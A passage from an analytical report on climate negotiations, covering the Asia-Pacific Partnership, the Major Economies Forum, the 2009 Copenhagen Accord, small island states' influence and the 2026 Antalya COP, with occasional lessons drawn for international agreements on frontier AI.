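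The number of countries in the talks had a more indirect effect. The governments that refused Kyoto targets objected that too few countries had duties, rather than to the number taking part in the talks. But at the first COP in 1995, governments had agreed that the talks leading to Kyoto would add no new commitments for developing countries. Because the talks worked by consensus, those countries could stop the others from reopening that agreement.

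Negotiating in a small group would have excluded most of the objectors, but China and India would still have had to accept limits, because leaving them out would have reproduced Kyoto's main weakness. Maamoun defends the protocol's results but thinks it was a mistake to involve only a small group of high emitters without setting ground rules for the rest. More recently, some of the largest economies have been the most reluctant to join climate coalitions outside the UN process, according to Just Security.

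US domestic politics better explains the later departures. Senators from both parties opposed Kyoto in 1997, but every US withdrawal from Paris or the convention came under President Trump, and his Democratic successor rejoined Paris within weeks of taking office. The United States abandoned both Kyoto and Paris after a change of president, although the two treaties were very different. A frontier AI agreement could face the same risk even if only a few governments negotiated it.

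## What did the Asia-Pacific Partnership and the Major Economies Forum do?

The Bush administration rejected Kyoto but continued climate talks in small groups it helped set up. The Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate worked with industry on cleaner technology from 2006 to 2011. The Major Economies Meeting began in 2007 for talks among the largest emitters, and became the Major Economies Forum under President Obama. Both groups included the United States, China and India, none of which had to meet a Kyoto target.

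### How the partnership worked

Australia, China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States announced the Asia-Pacific Partnership on 28 July 2005 in Vientiane, Laos. The White House issued a short statement a few hours beforehand and then let Australia's foreign minister chair the press conference, according to an account by the journalist Graeme Dobell quoted in Hudson's *Asia Pacific Partnership*. Canada joined in 2007. By their own count, the members accounted for more than half of the world's population, economy and energy use, according to Yu's *Climate Clubs and Global Decarbonization* (2019).

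The charter of the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate (2006) has no legal force and sets no emissions targets. Each member decided which activities to join and what to contribute, and could leave on 90 days' notice. A committee of all the members ran the partnership by consensus, the rule that critics blame for slow progress at the UN. Consensus probably caused fewer problems in the partnership, because a member that disliked a project could stay out of it.

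The Asia-Pacific Partnership worked through eight task forces. Three covered energy supply: cleaner fossil energy, power generation and transmission, and renewable energy. The other five covered aluminium, buildings and appliances, cement, coal mining, and steel. In each, officials and companies reviewed the state of the industry, compared the cost and performance of technologies, shared good practice and chose projects. The charter also mentions sharing information about national policies, but Yu found that the projects concentrated on providing information and helping markets work.

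The charter's aim for greenhouse gases is to reduce their "intensity", meaning emissions per unit of economic output. Intensity can fall while emissions rise. If an economy grows by 50% and its intensity falls by 20%, its emissions go up by 20%.

The intellectual case for the partnership came from a study by the Australian Bureau of Agricultural and Resource Economics. It estimated that if members developed cleaner technologies and these spread to other regions, world emissions in 2050 would be about 23% lower than otherwise. Yu cites Eckersley's observation that emissions would still more than double. Together, these figures imply that emissions in the study's projection would reach at least 2.6 times their starting level without the new technologies. The partnership also had no way to make companies or governments adopt the technologies.

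### What it spent and produced

The US administration proposed $52 million for the partnership in the 2007 budget year, according to a March 2006 government fact sheet, *Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate* (2006). By October 2007 the U.S. Department of State was describing a commitment of "up to $47 million" for the same year. Neither figure shows what the government spent. Contributions to the partnership were voluntary, and members normally paid their own costs. Yu concludes that a shortage of funds limited the partnership's support for research and the results of its information projects.

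The State Department counted nearly 100 projects and activities by then. Its leading example was a power station in Shanxi, China, that would burn methane from coal mines. The department credited a $500,000 grant from a US agency with attracting $120 million of investment, and it also credited a separate methane programme. The grant equalled about 0.4% of the investment. A grant that small can help a project start, but the department gave no evidence that the plant would have failed without it. The department also forecast, before anyone could measure the result, that energy labels on television sets in China would save 17.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

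According to Yu, a flagship cement project offered seminars, scholarships and exchanges of skilled workers, and more than 1,500 researchers and engineers took part. Its final report listed training events and workshops as the main results. Nobody checked afterwards whether cement companies had improved, and the project ended without filling the gaps in industry data that it had set out to fill. Other task forces published handbooks on clean technology or sent experts to inspect factories and recommend improvements.

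The United States closed the partnership in 2011. Many projects were still incomplete, and others moved to newer bodies. The two governments that led it had already changed, Australia's in 2007 and the US administration in 2009. Yu thinks it also offered too little to the governments that ran it, because most of its work served companies. It had no support from the EU and largely excluded environmental groups, so few outsiders had reason to defend it.

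Yu still credits the partnership with making small groups, and cooperation between governments and companies, more normal in climate policy. Several later bodies used similar methods. But the UN's 2002 development summit in Johannesburg had already promoted public-private partnerships, and Yu accepts that it is hard to attribute the wider interest in technology to this one group.

### Was it meant to rival Kyoto?

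Forum shopping means taking an issue to the forum that suits one's aims. States may do this to make faster progress or to avoid obligations. Rowan (2019), in *Participation and cooperation in global climate governance*, counts more than 60 climate institutions that states created outside the UN process, and argues that states had both motives. Critics of the Asia-Pacific Partnership accused the United States and Australia of using it to avoid obligations.

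Critics could cite statements by both the Australian and US governments. IEMA (2005) reported that Australia's prime minister, John Howard, called the new pact fairer and more effective than Kyoto. Yu quotes the Australian senator Ian Campbell, who called Kyoto a "failure in terms of saving the climate", and the US deputy secretary of state, Robert Zoellick, who called the partnership's approach a "better way". But Zoellick also said at the launch that the partnership would complement Kyoto and not detract from it. According to Down To Earth's *Complementing Kyoto*, ministers repeated this at their first meeting, in Sydney in January 2006, but signed no agreements there.

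The official texts are less clear. In their 2005 vision statement, the members said the partnership would be "consistent with" the UN climate convention and would "complement, but not replace" Kyoto. Yu reads the difference in wording as leaving room for conflict with Kyoto. The charter they adopted six months later weakens this reading, because it adds consistency with "other relevant international instruments". Yu has better evidence in comments by Australia's foreign minister, Alexander Downer, which suggest that the founders stressed "complement" partly to bring in Japan, which had hosted the Kyoto conference and had a target to meet.

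Jeffrey McGee and Ros Taplin, two Australian academics, argued against the partnership in several articles. *The Asia-Pacific partnership and market-liberal discourse in global climate governance* (2014) compares the ideas behind the partnership with those behind the UN treaties. The partnership relied on markets and voluntary action, while the treaties gave more weight to government intervention and to fairness between rich and poor countries. McGee and Taplin find the two approaches in "significant tension", which casts doubt on the claim that the partnership complemented the UN process.

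In their earlier article, *The role of the Asia Pacific Partnership in discursive contestation*, McGee and Taplin (2009) argue more specifically that the United States, Australia, Japan and Canada used the partnership to resist deeper targets for developed countries after 2012. This has some support, since Japan argued at the 2007 UN talks in Bali for industry-by-industry technology programmes and intensity targets as an alternative to binding limits. But a comparison of ideas cannot show that any government cut its emissions less because of the partnership.

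The political scientist Aynsley Kellow defended the partnership in *Is the Asia‐Pacific Partnership a viable alternative to Kyoto?* (2010), arguing that Kyoto had neither won commitments from important countries nor delivered results among those that joined. The partnership brought together seven countries with more than half of world emissions and gave them a place to understand each other better. Of the six founders, only Japan had a Kyoto target to meet.

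Kellow is right that Kyoto left most of these emissions unrestrained, but the partnership did too. It demanded no more of China and India than Kyoto did, and much less of the United States and Australia than Kyoto would have. Kyoto also offered a way to engage China and India on technology, since both had ratified it and hosted projects under its Clean Development Mechanism.

The US and Australian governments seem to have been forum shopping, judging by their own statements. The charge fits China and India poorly, because both preferred the UN process. Yu writes that pressure from developing countries inside the partnership, and from the EU and campaigners outside it, made the US and Australia soften their public hostility to Kyoto. There is also little sign that the partnership damaged Kyoto, which had taken effect before the partnership began. Japan kept its first Kyoto target.

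Governments could use a small AI group in the same way. The countries with the most compute might meet to share safety techniques and present this as an alternative to limits on what they build. The sharing could be useful, but it would not restrain any of them, even if every important country took part.

### A wider group of major economies

The Major Economies Meeting was the largest of the Bush administration's small climate groups. Its membership stayed the same when it became the Major Economies Forum. The 17 members were Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Russia, South Africa, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU and four countries that were then EU members held five of the 17 seats.

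The partnership had left out the EU, which opposed US attempts to move climate talks into smaller groups. The new forum included the EU and had a closer link to the UN negotiations. According to Dialogue Earth's *How the Major Economies Forum facilitates ambitious climate action*, its members were meant to agree among themselves first and then provide the political leadership to move the UN talks forward.

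The forum had no treaty and no fund for projects. The United States convened officials, ministers and sometimes leaders to discuss the issues on which the UN talks were stuck. Huseby and colleagues cite scholars who described existing small climate groups as little more than "discussion clubs". That description mostly fits the forum, although its members did make some joint decisions.

### The L'Aquila declaration

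When the leaders of the major economies met in Toyako, Japan, in July 2008, they supported a long-term global goal for reducing emissions but did not put a number on it. When they met again in L'Aquila, Italy, on 9 July 2009, five months before Copenhagen, they recognised the scientific view that warming above pre-industrial levels "ought not to exceed 2 degrees C".

The climate convention sets no temperature limit, but the EU had supported a limit of 2 °C since 1996. At L'Aquila, the leaders of the United States, China and India also endorsed that limit, and the Copenhagen Accord included it that December.

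The forum's leaders did not agree on how much to cut emissions. A day earlier, the G8 group of large industrialised countries had backed a 50% reduction in world emissions by 2050, with a cut of at least 80% by developed countries. China and India did not accept the global figure, and the forum's declaration left it out. The leaders promised only to work towards agreeing on a global goal for 2050 before the Copenhagen meeting.

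A worldwide target of a 50% cut in emissions implicitly limits developing countries' emissions once rich countries have chosen their own target. Suppose each group produces 50 of every 100 tonnes. If rich countries cut their emissions by 80%, they still emit 10 tonnes. The world total has to fall to 50, which leaves 40 for developing countries. They would have to cut their current emissions by 20% while their populations and economies grew. India and China therefore had reason to refuse the global target until they knew how much rich countries would cut and whether those countries would pay for cuts elsewhere.

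The 2 °C figure was easier to accept because it did not divide anything up among the members, so none of them had to do anything in particular. It did give later negotiators a standard for judging whether national pledges added up to enough.

Leaders at L'Aquila also launched a partnership on low-carbon technology and aimed to double public investment in research by 2015. The partnership published technology plans in December 2009, and Yu traces the Clean Energy Ministerial to those plans. The Ministerial, which first met in Washington in July 2010, brings energy ministers together and helps governments write clean energy policies. It came to include smaller countries with relevant experience, such as Denmark, and at the time of Yu's study its 24 members accounted for about 75% of world emissions.

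The Clean Energy Ministerial has lasted much longer than the Asia-Pacific Partnership. Yu argues that this is because it gave governments advice, training and technical help that they could use, and avoided arguments about replacing the UN process. Yu also reports that some countries wrote its recommendations into their policies and standards. But much of the evidence comes from the ministerial's own documents and website, so it is better evidence of what the group did than of how far emissions fell.

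### What the forum prepared for others to decide

Participants tend to value the forum more for its conversations than for its declarations. Daniel Reifsnyder, a former senior climate official at the US State Department, told Dialogue Earth that it allowed frank discussion at a very high level, where negotiators could break a problem into parts and look for ways around it. He said some breakthroughs never appeared in writing but changed what the main negotiators expected of each other.

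The forum also gave pairs of countries a chance to talk. The US climate envoy, Todd Stern, and his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, met there before their governments set up a separate channel. American and Indian officials used the forum in a similar way. Dialogue Earth also connects it with a joint climate statement by the United States and Brazil, and argues that it shaped many of the bilateral deals that helped lead to the Paris Agreement.

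This is plausible but hard to check. Reifsnyder worked for the government that ran the forum, and outsiders can't examine breakthroughs that nobody wrote down. The United States and China could also have met elsewhere. Their 2014 joint announcement came from bilateral talks, so at most the forum helped start the relationship behind it.

According to Dialogue Earth, the forum also influenced two agreements reached in 2016. One was a scheme for airlines to offset growth in emissions from international flights, adopted through the UN's civil aviation body. The other was the Kigali Amendment, in which parties to the ozone treaty agreed to reduce HFCs, greenhouse gases used mainly in cooling. Forum members had exchanged ideas on both subjects early on, and the United States, China, India and the EU later negotiated intensively there and elsewhere.

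Bodies open to nearly all states, rather than the forum, adopted these two agreements and the Paris Agreement. The large emitters seem to have used the forum to find out what they might accept from one another, and then to have needed a wider body to turn this into rules for everyone.

### Meetings with and without the United States

The forum was dormant for four years under President Trump's first administration. In 2017 the EU, Canada and China began holding a separate Ministerial on Climate Action to show continued support for the Paris Agreement, according to Climate Diplomacy. It filled much of the gap the forum left. It has also invited more governments, and more than 30 countries took part in 2020, according to the Government of Canada's *Ministerial meetings on climate action*.

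President Biden revived the Major Economies Forum in April 2021 during a climate summit to which he invited 40 countries. At a forum meeting that September, he promoted the Global Methane Pledge, a US-EU plan to cut methane emissions. Dialogue Earth reports that members offered their support, but China, India and Russia did not sign the pledge when it opened at COP26 two months later. Biden convened the forum's leaders again in 2022 and 2023.

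Dialogue Earth warned in early 2022 that the forum would have to become less dependent on American leadership to last. It does not seem to have done so. President Trump returned to office in 2025, and the forum is probably dormant again. An AI forum that relied on one government to call its meetings could lapse in the same way after an election, even if every other member wanted to continue.

The Ministerial on Climate Action has been steadier, perhaps because three governments share the work of convening it. It aims to advance action under the UN convention and the Paris Agreement, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada concludes the 9th Ministerial on Climate Action (MoCA9)* (2025). The Government of Canada's *9th Ministerial meeting on climate action* (2025) lists representatives of 25 governments at that meeting in Toronto, along with the head of the UN climate secretariat and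 the presidencies of COP29 and COP30. The three conveners published a summary in their own name, so participants did not have to negotiate a common text.

The EU, China and Canada again hosted the tenth meeting, held in Brussels on 22 and 23 June 2026, according to Japan's Ministry of the Environment's *Outcome of the 10th Ministerial on Climate Action (MOCA)* (2026). The United States was absent. Pacheco's *Climate cooperation must go on despite US absence, Chinese minister says* (2026) reports that ministers discussed what they expected from COP31 in Antalya. The ministerial can keep the other large emitters talking, but it cannot commit the United States, which is still the world's second-largest emitter.

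## What happened at Copenhagen in 2009?

In Bali in 2007, governments set the 2009 Copenhagen conference (COP15) as the deadline for deciding what would follow Kyoto's first target period. About 115 heads of state and government came for the last days of the conference that December. About two dozen of them negotiated a short political text, the Copenhagen Accord, but the full conference did not adopt it.

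### The universal text stalls

During 2009 the main draft grew to nearly 200 pages, with thousands of brackets around disputed wording, according to IISD's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009). Denmark held the presidency and wanted a smaller group to work from a Danish compromise text. Developing countries were already suspicious, because *The Guardian* had published a leaked Danish draft in the first week of the conference. When the presidency said on 16 December that it would put forward new texts, so many delegations objected that the talks lost a full day.

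The Danish prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, took over as COP president on Wednesday. On Thursday he gave way and promised to use only the parties' own drafts. Writing from the conference that day, Bodansky (2009) complained in *The Illegitimacy of “Legitimacy”* that delegates had argued almost entirely about procedure and that real negotiations had yet to begin.

Nine drafting groups, open to every party, started work that afternoon. By late evening the technology group had agreed on a new mechanism for spreading clean technology, but the group on emissions cuts reported that parties would not move from their positions on many paragraphs. The EU, Japan, the Marshall Islands and others asked for a small "friends of the chair" group. The G77 and China replied that any such group had to be open-ended, with each bloc choosing its own representatives. The meeting closed without settling the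 matter. At 3 am on Friday, most drafting groups still had little progress to report.

### Two dozen leaders, then five

Rasmussen organised a leaders' negotiation anyway, alongside the official talks. Rajamani (2010), in *The Making and Unmaking of the Copenhagen Accord*, counts 28 parties in it; other counts range from 25 to about 30. The group included all the major emitters, but also Grenada (which chaired the Alliance of Small Island States), Lesotho (which spoke for the least developed countries) and Sudan (which chaired the G77).

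The small group did not include the left-wing governments of the Bolivarian Alliance, such as Venezuela and Bolivia. Rajamani presumes that the presidency left them out because their positions, such as opposition to carbon markets, might have prevented any deal. She calls excluding them a misjudged risk, since they could still reject the result in the plenary.

Hoch (2009) reported for the US broadcaster PBS that President Obama joined an emergency meeting of 19 nations on Friday morning, and that China's premier, Wen Jiabao, skipped it. According to a *New York Times* report reposted by GENI, Wen stayed away from two such meetings that day, although he met Obama privately for an hour.

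*Der Spiegel* later obtained a secret recording of one leaders' meeting. Its reporters, Rapp, Schwägerl and Traufetter, describe the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, losing patience with China in front of two dozen heads of state. According to Dialogue Earth's *Recording reveals dramatic Copenhagen closing*, Chinese and Indian representatives refused any deal with concrete figures for global emissions cuts by 2020 and 2050, and the United States took the opportunity to move towards the non-binding pledges it favoured.

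*How and why did China wreck the COP15 climate deal*, in Physics Today, excerpts an opinion piece by someone who was in the room. The piece accuses China of deliberately wrecking the talks so that the West would be blamed. A simpler explanation is that China and India still objected to a global target for the same reason as at L'Aquila.

At 7 pm Obama met Wen again, along with Indian prime minister Manmohan Singh and Brazilian president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. AIT's *Obama Calls Climate Change Accord an Important Milestone*, a US government account, also lists South Africa's president, Jacob Zuma, as present. These five countries drafted the final deal. None of them had a Kyoto target, and no European leader took part, as World Nuclear News' *Copenhagen ends in disappointment* (2009) pointed out.

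Obama announced the deal at 10:30 pm, according to the White House's *President Obama at Copenhagen Climate Change Conference* (2009). Rasmussen had not yet presented it to the plenary, and many delegates first read about it on the internet.

### What the accord contained

The text of UNFCCC's *Copenhagen Accord* (2009) has twelve paragraphs. Its main terms are:

- **Temperature.** Countries should cut emissions so as to keep warming below 2 °C. A review by 2015 would consider a limit of 1.5 °C, which the small island states wanted.
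- **Pledges.** Industrialised countries would choose their own emissions targets for 2020, and developing countries would list the actions they planned. Both had until 31 January 2010 to send them in. The accord's two appendices were blank tables for this purpose.
- **Reporting.** Developing countries would report every two years and check their own actions, subject to "international consultations and analysis" that respected their sovereignty. Actions that received foreign support would face international checks.
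- **Finance.** Developed countries promised to provide close to $30 billion over 2010 to 2012. They also committed to a goal of raising $100 billion a year by 2020, from public and private sources, "in the context of meaningful mitigation actions and transparency on implementation". A new Green Climate Fund would handle a significant part of the money.

The accord set no global emissions target and no date by which emissions should peak. The wording on "consultations and analysis" was reportedly a compromise between China and the United States, which wanted outside scrutiny of China's actions.

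### The closing plenary

Rasmussen opened the plenary at 3 am on Saturday 19 December, proposed that the COP adopt the accord, and gave delegations an hour to read it and consult. Six states led the opposition, and IISD records their grounds:

- Tuvalu said the text lacked a scientific basis, an international insurance mechanism and any guarantee that Kyoto would continue. It also considered it disrespectful to announce a deal before the COP had seen it.
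- Venezuela said that only 25 of 192 countries had taken part and that nobody had given the presidency a mandate to negotiate.
- Bolivia objected to having 60 minutes to decide on "lives of millions of people". It wanted a 1 °C limit and a 49% cut in emissions by 2020.
- Cuba supported Bolivia and called the offer of money in exchange for adoption blackmail.
- Nicaragua wanted the conference to treat the accord as a submission from the countries that had negotiated it, and to continue the official talks later.
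- Sudan said that 2 °C of warming would devastate Africa and compared the accord with the Holocaust, which several delegations asked it to withdraw.

The objectors did not speak for their blocs. Grenada, on behalf of the small island states, defended both the text and the way leaders had negotiated it. Lesotho supported the text for the least developed countries, Algeria for the African Group and Ethiopia for the African Union. The president of the Maldives, whose country is among those most at risk from rising seas, wanted a 1.5 °C limit on warming but pleaded with the objectors not to block the text.

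The United Kingdom suggested adopting the accord and recording who had objected. Rasmussen replied that the consensus rule did not allow it. On the first day of the conference, Papua New Guinea had again proposed taking decisions by a two-thirds majority. Six objectors out of 194 parties could not have blocked a decision under that rule.

Rasmussen suspended the meeting at 8:03 am, and the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, helped broker a solution. At 10:35 am a vice-president of the COP proposed that the conference "takes note" of the accord, and nobody objected.

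### What "takes note" meant

By taking note of the accord, the COP acknowledged it without approving it. Werksman (2010) explains that no version of the accord would have been legally binding. Adoption would still have mattered, because the accord called for a fund, a technology mechanism and guidelines for reviewing developing countries' actions, and without the COP its supporters would have had to set these up themselves.

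The secretariat agreed to list any country that confirmed its support in writing. Australia, Canada, the EU and others also wanted the COP to help put the accord into practice, but China, Saudi Arabia, Venezuela and Bolivia opposed this. The Chinese delegate remarked that a "very small group" had negotiated the text, although China's premier had been one of the five leaders who settled it.

By 10 February 2010, more than ninety countries, which together produced over 80% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, had sent in pledges or asked to join the accord's list of parties, according to *The Copenhagen Climate Change Accord*, which Bodansky wrote for the American Society of International Law. China, India, Brazil and South Africa at first sent in their planned actions without expressly associating themselves with the accord. The official list of March 2010 names 114 parties, including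 those four, and the number later rose to about 140.

Some of these countries may have joined for the money. Rajamani cites a European Commission official who said countries might not qualify for the accord's funds unless they fully supported it, although the UK said it would not restrict its aid in this way. The length of the list is therefore weaker evidence of approval than it looks.

### How the accord entered UN decisions

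In Cancún in December 2010, the COP turned most of the accord into formal decisions, the Cancún Agreements. The Mexican presidency had consulted widely and repeatedly assured delegates that there was no hidden text. Bolivia still objected, mainly on the grounds that voluntary pledges would replace binding targets and allow far too much warming. The COP president, Mexico's foreign minister Patricia Espinosa, ruled that one country could not veto what all the others supported, and declared the decisions adopted. The UK had suggested something close to this at Copenhagen, but Rasmussen had faced six objectors there instead of one.

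The main parts of the accord survived as follows:

| Copenhagen Accord (2009) | Cancún Agreements (2010) | Later rules |
|---|---|---|
| Warming below 2 °C | COP recognises the goal and agrees to review it | Paris Agreement aims for well below 2 °C and for efforts towards 1.5 °C |
| Self-chosen pledges for 2020 | COP takes note of the pledges | Every party to Paris must submit an NDC |
| Reports every two years, with international consultations | COP sets up the reporting and review process | Paris creates a common reporting system, with flexibility for developing countries |
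| $100 billion a year by 2020 | COP recognises the goal | A 2015 COP decision extends it to 2025 |
| Green Climate Fund | COP establishes the fund | The fund also serves the Paris Agreement |

Developed countries met the $100 billion finance promise in 2022, two years late, when the total reached $115.9 billion by the OECD's count. The OECD counts loans at their full value, so the cost to the countries providing the money was much lower.

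### Did the small group rescue the talks?

Supporters of small groups can point to how quickly the leaders worked. Falkner notes that the accord also prepared the way for the Durban Platform, the 2011 decision that opened the talks leading to Paris. Bodansky stresses in his ASIL article that large developing countries agreed for the first time to list their emissions pledges in an international document and accept some outside scrutiny. They submitted them within weeks, without waiting for the COP to adopt anything.

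The universal talks might have done better, though, without the fight over small groups, which used up much of the final week. Most of what the leaders agreed on also came from earlier work. The major economies had endorsed the 2 °C limit at L'Aquila, and an open drafting group had agreed on the technology mechanism the night before. The EU had opened the conference by calling for about €100 billion a year by 2020. The leaders' main contribution was probably the bargain on pledges and scrutiny between the United States and the large developing countries.

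Critics saw the accord as a blow to the UN process. The American environmentalist Bill McKibben called it a declaration that "small and poor countries don't matter", according to Dialogue Earth's *Copenhagen discord*. IISD found that most parties considered the leaders' group representative enough. But that judgement fits the group of 28 better than the five countries that settled the final terms, none of which was a small island state or a least developed country.

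Secrecy made the plenary angrier, but it doesn't explain every objection. Sudan had a place in the leaders' group and still condemned the result. Bolivia rejected similar terms again after the more open talks in Cancún, so at least part of its objection was to the terms themselves. The other five objecting countries did not block the Cancún decisions, which suggests that a better process can reduce opposition.

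The Belfer Center's *The International Climate Change Regime* argues that Copenhagen's failure had deeper causes than poor chairing and that states should also use other forums. The Cancún talks a year later partly contradict this, because the same parties adopted much of the Copenhagen Accord under the same consensus rule. But their task was easier, because the large emitters had already settled their main differences in Copenhagen.

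The accord's institutions did depend on the universal forum, because the Green Climate Fund and the review process needed a COP decision to operate within the UN system. The pledges seem to have depended on it less, since countries had already made them and they stayed voluntary after Cancún. A few major compute holders could likewise announce limits on frontier AI without asking anyone else, but they would need other countries' agreement for inspections or reporting there.

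## How did small island states gain influence in universal talks?

Small island states produce about 1% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, so a limit on emissions would work almost as well without them. Talks among only the states able to solve the problem would exclude them. Yet in the UN talks they won the aim of keeping warming to 1.5 °C, which many large emitters had resisted, and with other developing countries they won a fund for climate damage. One of them, Vanuatu, then led the campaign that brought climate change before the International Court of Justice.

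### A bloc of 39

The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) formed in 1990, before talks on the climate convention began. Its 39 members make up about a fifth of the convention's parties. They are in the Pacific, the Caribbean, the Indian Ocean and elsewhere, and include a few low-lying mainland countries such as Belize and Guyana. Small island states also have a reserved seat on the COP's bureau, the group of officials that helps the president run the talks.

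The alliance often wrote its proposals early, so other countries had to respond to them. In 1994 Trinidad and Tobago submitted a draft protocol on the alliance's behalf, the first in the talks that led to Kyoto. It would have made industrialised countries cut carbon dioxide emissions to 20% below 1990 levels by 2005. The Kyoto Protocol was much weaker, but the alliance had formally proposed binding cuts before the first COP met.

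Many island delegations had only a handful of people, so they divided the subjects among themselves and relied on outside experts. Lawyers from the Foundation for International Environmental Law and Development, a London organisation, helped with drafting. Later, scientists at the German institute Climate Analytics supplied evidence on the effects of different levels of warming.

Under the consensus rule, the islands could also refuse to agree, as Tuvalu did at Copenhagen. But blocking a decision is worse for them than for an oil exporter, which gains from delay. An island that blocks a weak agreement may get no agreement at all. The threat to block works best when many vulnerable countries make it together and the other side badly wants a deal.

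Small island states also gained influence from their moral standing. They had done almost nothing to cause climate change and could lose their territory to it, so it was embarrassing for a large emitter to be seen overruling them. Their support also mattered to China and India, which both negotiate through the G77 and China, because their claim to speak for poor countries weakens if the most threatened ones disagree.

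### From 2 °C to 1.5 °C

In September 2009 the alliance's leaders called for limiting warming to well below 1.5 °C. At Copenhagen they won only a promise to review the matter by 2015.

Between 2013 and 2015, about 70 experts answered delegates' questions in the review's public sessions. The final report described 2 °C as an upper limit to defend and less warming as preferable. Saudi Arabia resisted turning this finding into a formal decision, but the islands could now cite a process that every government had approved. By the Paris conference, more than 100 countries supported 1.5 °C.

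The Paris Agreement included 1.5 °C as a limit to aim for, but this did not change the pledges that governments had brought. In its own decision, the COP estimated that those pledges would lead to emissions of 55 billion tonnes in 2030, when even a 2 °C path required limiting them to 40 billion.

The wording had more effect later. The COP asked the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, to study warming of 1.5 °C, and its 2018 report found that to stay within that limit, the world would have to bring carbon dioxide emissions to net zero around 2050. Britain and the EU then wrote 2050 targets into law. The islands had changed the standard by which people judged governments, though no large emitter had promised to meet it.

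### Tony de Brum's coalition

Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, helped get the 1.5 °C goal into the Paris Agreement. About six months before the Paris conference, he began holding private meetings with ministers from rich and poor countries. About 15 ministers took part at first.

The group went public as the High Ambition Coalition on 8 December 2015, in the conference's second week. That day the EU announced a common position with 79 African, Caribbean and Pacific countries. The United States joined on 9 December and Brazil on 11 December. Members wanted a legally binding agreement with a long-term goal, recognition of the 1.5 °C warming limit, a review of pledges every five years and a common system for tracking progress. On the last day of the conference, de Brum and other ministers walked into the hall together wearing strips of coconut leaf.

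The usual figure of more than 100 members is a high estimate of the coalition's size, because it counts whole blocs whose governments had not necessarily all agreed to join. The coalition had no formal membership, and China and India stayed out.

Critics thought the coalition served the United States and the EU. It split the developing countries and isolated China and India just as rich countries were trying to loosen the old division of duties between rich and developing countries. The EU's announcement also came with €475 million in climate support for its African, Caribbean and Pacific partners. The COP decision that accompanies the Paris Agreement states that the agreement's article on climate damage provides no basis for "any liability or compensation", which the United States had wanted very much.

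De Brum's defenders can reply that Washington had not backed a 1.5 °C aim before, and that the five-yearly reviews were an old demand of vulnerable countries. The agreement looks like a trade in which both sides got what they valued. The islands obtained a stricter aim and regular reviews, while the large emitters kept control of their pledges and limited their exposure to claims for damages. Several Pacific states still considered the question of damages open, and declared when they joined the agreement that they were giving up no rights under international law.

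### Thirty years to a fund

"Loss and damage" is the negotiators' term for harm from climate change that countries have not avoided by cutting emissions or adapting. Vanuatu raised the subject for AOSIS in 1991, before the convention existed, by proposing an insurance pool to compensate low-lying islands for sea-level rise. Industrialised countries would have paid for it, with half of each country's share based on its national income and half on its carbon dioxide emissions. The convention left out the pool and mentioned insurance only in passing.

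In 2013 the COP created a body to study loss and damage, but gave it no money to pay out. In 2021 the G77 and China asked for a dedicated finance facility. The United States and the EU opposed it, and the countries asking for it had to accept a series of discussions instead.

The next year's COP met in Egypt, a few months after floods had devastated Pakistan, which was chairing the G77. Developing countries stayed united. In the last days, the EU dropped its opposition on condition that the money went to the most vulnerable countries and that more governments could be asked to contribute. The United States then dropped its opposition too. IIED credits years of incremental work and a final push from the Egyptian presidency, and argues that the deal was possible only within the multilateral framework.

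At the same conference, the G7 and a group of vulnerable countries launched an alternative, an insurance scheme called the Global Shield. Donors could have offered only that, and some would have preferred to. The universal forum made that harder, because the G77 could hold up the rest of the package until it got a fund.

The fund is small. Governments pledged about $700 million when it opened in 2023. One widely used estimate puts developing countries' losses at $290 billion to $580 billion a year by 2030, so those one-off pledges would cover less than 0.3% of one year's losses. The islands could get the fund created through consensus, but contributions are voluntary and no COP rule could compel them.

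### The opinion Vanuatu sought

In 2019 a group of law students at the University of the South Pacific's campus in Vanuatu began asking Pacific governments to take climate change to the International Court of Justice. The UN General Assembly can request the court's opinion by majority vote, so the large emitters had no veto. Vanuatu's government took up the idea and built a group of sponsors from several regions. In March 2023 the assembly adopted the request without a vote, with more than 130 states as co-sponsors.

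Several large emitters and oil producers told the court that the climate treaties alone defined what states had to do. The court unanimously disagreed on 23 July 2025. Its main findings were:

- States also have duties under general international law, including a duty to prevent significant harm to the environment and a duty to cooperate. These apply to states outside the climate treaties.
- Parties to the Paris Agreement do not have complete freedom over their pledges. Each pledge has to reflect the party's highest possible ambition, and together the pledges should be capable of keeping warming to 1.5 °C.
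- A state may break international law by failing to protect the climate from emissions, including through fossil fuel production, exploration licences and subsidies.
- A state that breaks these duties may owe reparation, but the injured state has to show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link.

The court treated 1.5 °C as the parties' primary goal, relying partly on later COP decisions. Wording that had looked aspirational in 2015 had therefore gained some legal weight.

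The islands can cite the advisory opinion in national courts and in the talks, although it is not binding and it will be difficult to prove that one country's emissions caused a particular loss. *The COP We Need #6* (Goodfellow, 2026), a campaigner's account of COP31, reports that Vanuatu's climate minister, Ralph Regenvanu, cited the duty to cooperate at the conference and said that negotiators were subverting it "in the name of consensus".

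### The Antalya Pact

COP31 opened in Antalya, Turkey, on 9 November 2026. Turkey held the presidency and Australia's climate minister, Chris Bowen, ran the negotiations. The talks were due to end on Friday 20 November but lasted until Sunday evening, making it the longest COP in history, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

The Antalya Pact was the conference's "cover decision", a political text that covers matters outside the technical agenda. It came in two parts. A two-page decision under the convention dealt with less sensitive subjects, such as a programme on mountains. The longer decision, under the Paris Agreement, contained the disputed passages on energy and money. Exame (2026), a Brazilian magazine, lists its main terms:

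- Electricity would rise to 35% of final energy use by 2035, with no requirement that it come from renewable sources.
- Carbon capture would grow to the scale of billions of tonnes by the same year, which Saudi Arabia had demanded.
- Countries would make efforts to at least triple finance for adaptation by 2035, but the text gave no baseline for the calculation.

The Antalya draft acknowledged that warming was likely to pass 1.5 °C but never mentioned fossil fuels. Governments had agreed at COP28 in Dubai in 2023 to transition away from them. The draft only "recalled" that decision, as Goodfellow points out, so a reader would have to look it up to find the commitment.

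Countries took these positions in the closing plenary, according to Exame:

| Position on the pact | Countries and groups |
|---|---|
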